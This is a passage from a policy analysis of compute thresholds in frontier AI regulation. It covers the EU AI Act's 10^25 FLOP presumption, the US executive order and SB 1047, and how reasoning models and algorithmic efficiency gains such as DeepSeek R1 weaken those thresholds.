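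Where a threshold is set also changes the governance lag. If the lag is counted from the release of the first model to cross the threshold, the EU agreement came 270 days after GPT-4, while the US order has a negative lag. But the US lag is negative because the order's threshold left out every existing model, as the voluntary commitments had in July. The US head start was also short. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a run twice the size of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's would follow within six months.

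### How Article 51 works

The AI Act puts a model in its systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, so the Commission does not have to prove anything about what such a model can do.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex, include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts the EU threshold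 with the US order by calling the EU threshold sufficient but not necessary, though it is sufficient only until the provider rebuts the presumption that the threshold creates.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The second condition matters more in practice, because a company can use the parameter rule to calculate total compute before training starts. For example, a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens will exceed 10^25. The Commission expects its discussions with such companies to begin early in development. If companies comply, the AI Office should also know fairly precisely when each model crosses the threshold, while outsiders can only estimate the date.

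The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", in the Act's words. The word "exceptionally" suggests that few such arguments should succeed. A provider that fails must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Publishing the model under an open-source licence does not exempt the provider from these duties.

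Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission updates the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission now says on its website that the threshold is under review.

### The case for compute as a first filter, and Hooker's objections

Heim and Koessler argue for compute mainly on practical grounds. A regulator can know a model's training compute before training begins, but can test its capabilities only once the model exists. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check how much compute was used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to manipulate. With the same algorithms, using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a company can make a model do badly on a particular test without making it less capable. Because cost rises with compute, a high threshold spares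 small developers. At a chip rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 and $70 million at 10^26, somewhat less than the Commission's estimate.

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk only indirectly. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, so the connection between compute and risk is looser still. They therefore want to use a threshold only to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny to decide which safeguards a model needs. EU law already uses a simple number in this way for online platforms, which have to assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU.

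Hooker doubts that even the first step is reliable. Much of the evidence concerns small models that outperform larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms the much larger Falcon-180B. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best scores on a public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

These comparisons use parameter counts, but the legal thresholds are set in training compute. Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon-180B, but Meta trained it on far more text for its size. Its training compute was about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon's. Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability only gradually, and that regulators can adjust the threshold as this happens. Even so, a fivefold reduction in compute would bring a training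 run the size of GPT-4's well under 10^25 FLOP.

Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about specialised models. On a test of picking out objects in images, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while a Google model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This is a weaker objection to the two thresholds because lawmakers drew them for general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and would leave part of that problem to other rules.

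Hooker also objects that training compute leaves out much of what makes a finished product capable. Letting a model reason at length, search for information or use software tools adds little or nothing to its training compute, yet some of these techniques can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Heim and Koessler use the same range, and suggest that regulators judge models with these improvements included and perhaps set the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer. That buffer would not cover improvements equivalent to 10 to 20 times more compute. Heim and Koessler also expected that these techniques would not let a model catch up with one trained on vastly more compute. The two sides were debating this before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

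Critics also complain that the laws did not specify how to count training compute. Some models use only a few of their many parts, or "experts", for each token, so the total depends on whether one counts all of them. It is also unclear how to count when one company continues training a model that another started. Recital 111 settles part of this for the EU by including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a very large body of text. They note that fine-tuning general-purpose models usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent. They argue that such details hardly matter when the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold every year.

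That was a reasonable position in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when lawmakers drafted the Act. But the position works better for the frontier as a whole than for a particular company near the threshold, because even 1 percent more training compute would have put Inflection-2 over it.

Two models with the same training compute can also differ greatly in safety. Hooker points out that the law assigns both the same level of risk even if one developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and the other has not. A first filter can tolerate this mistake if it imposes only light duties on developers. The US order required only reports, so its threshold can be defended well as a first filter. The EU attaches heavier duties to its threshold, including a duty to reduce risks,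 so there the defence depends on whether the AI Office accepts well-founded rebuttals and scales the duties to what evaluations find. Heim and Koessler themselves recommend scaling the duties in this way.

The two sides nearly agree on the order's limit of 10^23 for biological models. Hooker notes that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that much compute without presenting a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are themselves uncertain whether the limit made sense, because researchers know much less about how the abilities of biological models grow with compute, and many more organisations can afford to train one.

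Critics of compute thresholds still need another way to decide which models to examine. Hooker would combine compute with measures of performance in a risk index. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, argues that the critics' alternatives would hurt start-ups, which a compute threshold spares from testing. In August 2025, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* found experts divided over what role compute thresholds should play.

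Finally, Hooker objects to using a fixed number for a technology that changes quickly, and would replace it with a threshold that moves automatically to a chosen percentile of the models released each year. Heim and Koessler consider a similar option, a threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest training run, but they think officials would still need to adjust it by judgement. They also show that it is unclear whether to raise or lower a threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given amount of compute then produces a more capable model, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because more small companies can afford to cross it. The AI Act mentions both developments without explaining which should take priority. Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing a threshold at least every couple of months. The US order directed the Commerce Department to update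 its conditions "as needed on a regular basis" and the AI Act directs the Commission to act "when necessary", but neither set a date for the first revision.

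## Enactment, veto and repeal, January 2024 to May 2025

On 21 May 2024, the Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval, and the California Senate passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). Both measures included a compute threshold, and the California bill reused the 10^26 FLOP threshold from the US executive order. By May 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump had revoked the executive order. The AI Act remained law, but its duties for frontier developers had not yet begun.

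The AI Act's lag is the easiest of the three to measure because the Act passed every stage and each stage has a date. Even so, Kumar and Manning (2025) misdate its adoption in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, placing it in December 2023, when negotiators had only reached a political agreement. The error doesn't affect their forecast of how many models will cross the thresholds, but in a study of governance lag it would shorten the time between GPT-4's release and enactment from 434 days to 270.

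### What SB 1047 would have required

California legislators introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, 330 days after GPT-4's release, and the Assembly passed it on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The full text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, goes much further than the executive order's reporting duty.

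Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. It would have had to publish the protocol, without trade secrets and similar details. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable, whereas the executive order contained no such prohibition.

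Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from January 2026, pay for an independent audit every year. Also from 2026, the attorney general could have sought penalties for violations that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model at the bill's minimum cost. California could have sought these penalties seven months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

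The bill also set a date for revising its threshold, which neither the AI Act nor the executive order did. It would have required a state agency to update the compute figure by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency could not have changed the cost test, which would have risen only with consumer prices. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to qualify. If the price of compute halved, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Real prices were probably higher, so the cost test may not have mattered in 2024. As compute got cheaper, though, the test would have exempted increasingly large training runs.

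### The governor's reason for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, 565 days after GPT-4's release. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law that covered only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not take into account how people used a model. It would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

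The argument about small models is the under-inclusion problem Gupta and colleagues had raised. It is a good reason to add rules for small models, but it does little to justify rejecting rules for large ones, since the veto left both without any. The argument about use favours an approach closer to the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which required little of general-purpose models.

Newsom had a stronger case when he asked for rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. No publicly known model had crossed 10^26 FLOP when he wrote, so legislators had no example of what they were regulating. OpenAI had also released o1-preview earlier that month, and part of that model's ability came from compute that the bill's threshold did not count.

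He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". By that standard, the veto was a setback. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so SB 1047 would have been in force in February 2025, when the developer xAI released Grok-3, probably the first model above the bill's compute threshold. California instead waited until late 2025 for SB 53, a narrower successor.

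### Developers did report under the executive order

Companies had to report under the order even though its threshold was above every known model. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models that might qualify. The bureau's later notice in the Federal Register (2024) confirms that it used this survey to collect the information the order required. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) and the Commerce Department both state that, by the order's first anniversary, companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

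Neither statement names a company or gives a number, and the law makes the survey answers confidential. In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The number could have been zero even though developers had reported, because the survey also went to companies that were only planning such models. The evidence therefore shows that developers reported, but not that any of them reported a finished model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

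The comparison with the EU changes if the lag is measured to the first compulsory demand for information. The US survey came 318 days after GPT-4's release, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests after 1,259 days. By this measure, the United States was ahead by 941 days, or about two years and seven months.

A single survey goes out of date, so the bureau proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Every quarter, companies would have had to disclose any training run above 10^26 FLOP that was underway or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent them detailed questions to answer within 30 days. The Biden administration never finalized the rule, as *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes. Work on it stopped on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order. The duty to submit safety test results ended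 the same day, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Grok-3 crosses the threshold

About four weeks later, xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in its data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. By this account, no model released during the order's 448 days exceeded its threshold.

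Grok-3 may not have been the first, because Epoch AI's data include only publicly known models, and many developers disclose too little for an estimate. For 2023, the data contain 70 notable new models but compute figures for only 44 of them. The bureau's notice from September 2024 also put the threshold above "all or virtually all models in use", but the two sources are not independent. The notice's footnote cites an earlier list by Epoch AI, although the bureau also had the companies' confidential answers.

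The duty also applied to training, including planned training, rather than to release, so xAI's obligation depended on what it was doing before 20 January. At an illustrative utilisation of one third, the smallest cluster that the order made reportable would take about 35 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is longer than the gap between the revocation and the release. A bigger cluster would be faster, but a developer also needs time to fine-tune and test a model before releasing it. xAI had therefore almost certainly started the training run, and may well have crossed the threshold, while the duty still applied. It is not public whether xAI told the Commerce Department.

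The rule ended in January 2025, just before the release of the first model it would have covered, but contrary to the common account, such a model was probably already in training. The government mainly lost its claim to test results for the finished model.

### The export framework

In its last weeks, the Biden administration reused the 10^26 FLOP threshold in an export framework, the AI Diffusion Framework. Kumar and Manning explain that it applied requirements to "controlled models" above that threshold to keep the lead in AI among the United States and its allies. It was a trade and security measure and did not replace the order's reports on safety tests.

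The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, about four months after its publication. Some of the guidance that followed based licence requirements on what exporters know about a model's possible uses rather than on how much compute went into training it. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, exporters may need a licence for AI training chips if they know that the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries under an arms embargo, including China.

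Using Epoch AI's estimates, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 by April 2025. But at the end of May, none of the compute-based rules in this table placed a duty on these models' developers.

| Rule | Proposal, days from GPT-4 | Enactment or issue, days from GPT-4 | End | Code on 31 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | −692 | 434 | None | Enacted, model duties not yet applied |
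| SB 1047 | 330 | Never | Vetoed on day 565 | Failed bill |
| US executive order | No public draft | 230 | Revoked on day 678 | Repealed after 448 days |
| US quarterly reporting rule | 547 | Never | Halted on day 678 | Abandoned proposal |
| US export framework | No public draft | About 22 months | Withdrawn after about 26 months | Withdrawn after about 4 months |

### How to code failed and repealed rules

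Existing datasets do not always keep the dates needed to measure lag. AGORA, one of the main archives of AI laws, gives each document a proposal date, a latest status and the date of that status. The status can be proposed, enacted or defunct, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, so when a rule is repealed, the repeal date replaces the enactment date. A revoked order and a vetoed bill also receive the same label, even though only the order ever bound companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a digital policy tracker, avoids this problem by recording the revocation as a separate event with its own date.

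Researchers at MIT used a language model to classify AGORA's documents and found that, among those written as binding law, 43 percent were enacted and 46 percent were defunct. Most of the defunct documents are probably bills that expired rather than laws that were repealed, because AGORA aims to collect every federal bill on AI since 2020. A study that kept only the enacted documents would still exclude more than half of those written as binding law.

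Leaving out vetoed and repealed measures can greatly shorten the measured lag. The EU enacted a lasting law on frontier models 434 days after GPT-4's release. California and the US federal government still had none on 31 May 2025, 809 days after the release. A dataset of surviving laws would include only the EU and give an average lag of 434 days. If the other two are counted as open cases, with lags of at least 809 days, the average is at least 684 days.

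Although leaving out repealed rules understates the wait for a lasting rule, it can overstate the wait for a first one. The executive order came well before the AI Act became law, so dropping it makes governments' first binding responses look slower than they were.

For a vetoed bill, the record should date each chamber's vote as well as the veto. Statisticians call the veto a competing event because it rules out the outcome being studied, the bill's enactment. The count of days for the bill stops at the veto, but the count for its jurisdiction continues. SB 1047 failed on day 565, and California's count continued until the state enacted SB 53.

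The record for a repealed rule needs both an enactment date and an end date. The executive order lasted 448 days from its signature, but at most 360 days from the survey that first required companies to respond. The record should also note whether the rule was in force on the trigger date. Otherwise, the order would have a negative lag of more than 15 months for Grok-3's release and would look like foresight, even though no reporting duty existed that day.

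The provisions of a large order are best coded separately because they do not all end at the same time. The White House counted more than a hundred completed actions under Biden's order, and a software industry representative told IAPP that the completed work would probably remain in place unless agencies replaced it. Trump's follow-up order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. The end date of 20 January 2025 is therefore right for the reporting duty, but any guidance agencies had already issued needs its own end date.

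## Reasoning models and cheaper training weaken the thresholds, September 2024 to July 2025

A compute threshold works well as long as the most capable models are also the ones that used the most training compute. Two releases weakened that link. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which owed part of its ability to computation it performed while answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built with about a third of the training compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

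### Gaining ability after the main training run

Both companies taught their models to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI published few details. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), beginning with an experimental version called R1-Zero. The company took a language model that had only been through pre-training, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics and coding. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A correct final answer earned a reward, and so did the right format, but the quality of the reasoning earned nothing. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others in its group:

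advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

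After 10,400 steps of this training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, often to thousands of tokens, because it started to check its work and try other approaches, neither of which DeepSeek had taught it to do.

This stage took very little compute. Each step used 512 answers, so the whole run used about 5.3 million. At the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, those answers would have contained about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and writing a token and then learning from it takes about eight operations per parameter. The total is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2 percent of the compute used to train the base model. This estimate leaves out some extra computation that long answers require, but most answers were well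 short of the maximum, so the true share was probably smaller. A count of training operations includes this stage, but the stage adds little to the total.

The training total excludes the compute a model uses while answering, so it stays the same however long the model reasons. For a model of this size, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP, and a reasoned answer of 10,000 tokens takes 20 times as much. DeepSeek also raised R1-Zero's score on contest questions from 77.9 to 86.7 percent without further training, by having it answer each question 16 times and taking the most common answer.

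Lawmakers could not simply add the two kinds of compute. Matching the compute used to train the base model would take more than four billion of those 10,000-token answers, so a combined total would mostly measure how popular a model was. Ability depends on the compute spent on each answer, which users and operators can change from one question to the next.

Reasoning training had a large effect on the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 tests into one capability scale for 179 models. GPT-4 scores 1.60, and GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, scores 2.09. The earlier reasoning model o1 scores 2.28 at its high setting. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate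 that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as roughly 10 times the training compute would have achieved. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP would do about as well on those tests as an ordinary model trained with 10^26.

### DeepSeek's models and the EU threshold

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) provides both inputs for the parameter rule, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

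6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and about 3 percent of the US one. This figure is the right one because it counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold.

The hardware data support an estimate below 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reports that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to average about 1,000 trillion operations per second, twice the rate in the Commission's H100 example. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

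Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the cleanest comparison because Meta also published its training inputs. Meta used more than 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, yet DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed every other open model on demanding tests of knowledge. V3 scored 75.9 percent on MMLU-Pro and 59.1 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek rates V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests, though it was behind both on short factual questions in English and slightly behind Claude on software engineering.

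After reasoning training, R1 scored 71.5 percent on the hardest part of GPQA. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, describes its reasoning as on par with o1's. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much less DeepSeek used. R1 did not match o1 at everything. DeepSeek admits that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because the company had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

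R1 is the clearest early case of under-inclusion, in which a threshold misses a capable model because its developer used less compute. Heim and Koessler had expected that techniques such as longer reasoning would not let a model catch up with one trained on vastly more compute. The 11-fold gap in the DeepSeek case is within the range of 5 to 20 times that they allowed for such techniques, so it does not quite refute them. But it shows that a gap of that size is enough to take a model near the frontier out of the EU's presumption.

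The omission matters because R1 carried some of the risks the systemic-risk rules address. DeepSeek warns that users who bypass R1's safeguards could get more workable plans for dangerous acts such as making explosives, and that anyone can weaken those safeguards by training the public version further. A developer has to assess and reduce such risks only if its model exceeds the threshold, otherwise qualifies as one of the most advanced, or is designated by the Commission.

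### The arithmetic of an ageing threshold

DeepSeek's low compute was partly the result of a long trend. Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute that developers need for a given level of ability. Suppose that requirement falls by a factor g every year. After t years, a threshold T corresponds to a higher level of capability:

effective threshold = T × g^t

The result is the compute that the same capability would have required in the year when lawmakers set the threshold. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP on 9 December 2023, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, 967 days or about 2.65 years later. The most widely used value of g is 3, and 3^2.65 is about 18. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP in August 2026 would therefore be about as capable as one that would have needed 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023. In effect, the EU threshold had risen above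 the original US one, although the figure in the law was unchanged.

By the same formula, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023 with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP by August 2026. The EU would have had to cut its threshold to that figure to keep covering the same capability.

Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check. V3 was at least as capable as the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and was trained with less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. This implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of nearly three each year, or more if V3 was clearly better.

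Whether this drift is a defect depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to catch models that can help someone build a biological weapon, the danger does not shrink when other models improve, and a threshold that lets the same ability through three years later has failed. SB 1047 had this kind of aim. The AI Act's main test is instead whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) confirm that the Commission does not regard this as a fixed level of capability. A model that only equals GPT-4 is far from the most advanced in 2026, so leaving it out is consistent with the Act. The worrying cases for the EU are therefore models like R1, which are below the threshold but close to the frontier.

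### Why estimates of g range from 2 to 60

The value of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well models predicted text. The paper used a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. It found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every 8 months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, so the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. The study covered only pre-training, and its data ended before reasoning models appeared.

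Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated g from their capability scale instead. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from additional compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. The value used for k, 0.168, is an average across families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k, since it rests on three families of four models each. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, while using the Llama 3.1 family gives 20.

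Their figures also suggest roughly what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do by 2026. Starting from GPT-4's score of 1.60, subtracting 0.12 for the smaller amount of compute and adding 0.297 a year for the 3.4 years to August 2026 gives about 2.5, the score of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025.

A simpler method is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied this to models from 2023 to 2025. The median of the lines gives a g of 16, and an average with subjective weights gives 60. The lines often rest on only a few models, so a single pair can distort them badly. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training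 compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million times a year.

Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, counting all training compute, including reinforcement learning. The table applies the main estimates to the 2.65 years between the EU agreement and the start of enforcement. Its lowest value comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Ho, that paper's experiments imply a factor of 2.23 a year for runs of around 10^23 FLOP.

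| Estimate | g per year | Drift by August 2026 | Effective EU threshold (FLOP, 2023 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23 | 8 times | 8 × 10^25 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 18 times | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 115 times | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 440 times | 4.4 × 10^27 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1,500 times | 1.5 × 10^28 |
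| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 51,000 times | 5.1 × 10^29 |

The last row is hard to believe as a statement about the threshold, because MIRI measured catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Later developers can learn from the leader's published methods and sometimes train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. DeepSeek may have benefited too. It says it did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs to V3's pre-training data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained a large number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Catch-up rates are still the relevant ones for a regulator worried about followers like DeepSeek, but they are much less informative about how far a leading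 developer could get with 10^25 FLOP.

Some researchers measure efficiency in use rather than in training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models and removes the part due to cheaper hardware, which leaves an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined this figure with three estimates from training and arrived at about 2.5, noting that the sources differ by an order of magnitude. These figures show how quickly long reasoning gets cheaper, which is a problem for training thresholds, but they should not be used in the formula as measures of training efficiency.

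g may also not be a single number, because some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, the transformer (a new type of network) and a better balance between model size and training data. Its experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation.

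If the finding holds, it affects the formula in two ways. Developers had adopted both changes before December 2023, so a g measured over those years includes gains that cannot happen again. Scale dependence would also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to small training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version of the idea, in which better algorithms stop helping once training compute stops growing. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is more pessimistic, cites rates from 3 to 60 times a year. It argues that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds until compute-based rules became unworkable, because dangerous models could be trained on hardware nobody monitors.

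A cautious estimate is that g was between 2 and 10 over this period. Even if g was 2, the EU threshold would have drifted by a factor of 6 before anyone could enforce its rules. The uncertainty about g matters for how far lawmakers should move the threshold, but it barely affects the case for reviewing a fixed threshold regularly.

### Caputo's case against scale as the basis for regulation

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) drew a broader conclusion from the same events. Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wrote the essay in January 2025, just after Trump revoked the US executive order. The essay argues that nearly every major rule on frontier AI assumes that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. That assumption made regulation convenient, because big runs need scarce chips and energy, only a few rich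 companies can afford them, and their results are roughly predictable. Officials therefore knew whom to watch and could leave small developers alone.

Caputo thought this period might be ending. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and good training text was limited. One estimate put the world's stock at 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. If progress continued through reasoning rather than scale, more companies could reach the frontier in more ways, and laws based on scale would become less effective just as the risks grew.

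Article 51's compute threshold creates only a presumption, but the AI Office cannot examine every general-purpose model, so Caputo expected the office to rely in practice on the threshold and an informal sense of which companies matter. Both would fail if unfamiliar developers started producing strong models. Caputo also pointed out that the Act regulates "models", although systems and agents built around them were becoming important sources of risk. The essay recommends more transparency, more expertise inside government, and monitoring of other inputs, such as data and the compute used for answering.

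One reply is that the most capable models will still be above the threshold, because the leading developers never stopped training at the largest scale and are adding reasoning on top of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest runs at probably more than 10^26 FLOP and the growth of training compute for the biggest models at about 5 times a year. The data shortage was also further off than it looked. The same report puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5 times a year, and at that rate it takes more than three years to get from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. Reasoning training also needs a strong base model, and DeepSeek concludes that its pre-trained model already had the potential for complex reasoning.

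Later models give both sides some support. Caputo was right that progress no longer depended on ever larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, well above GPT-4.5's 2.09. In February 2026, Ho wrote that capabilities had still improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

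But GPT-5 was probably still above the EU threshold. If Grok 4 used at least as much compute as Grok 3, which used more than 10^26 FLOP, then a fifth of Grok 4's compute is more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This doesn't establish whether GPT-5 exceeded the US threshold of 10^26, so that threshold is more likely than the EU's to miss a leading model.

In September 2026, an official could still have found the three leading models in Epoch AI's ranking by watching only the best-known developers of 2023. The three were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 164, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 162. Epoch AI had predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would probably not repeat GPT-5's saving in compute with GPT-6.

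The reply works for the leading developers, whose models a threshold of 10^25 still catches, but not for followers. The fact that the biggest developers train far above the threshold does not show that everyone below it is harmless, and R1 came within months of o1. Caputo's argument is therefore stronger if the rules are meant to cover every developer with a near-frontier model than if they are meant to cover only the few who get there first.

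### What the Commission counts as training compute

The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, 15 days before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. An annex explains how a provider should count compute towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

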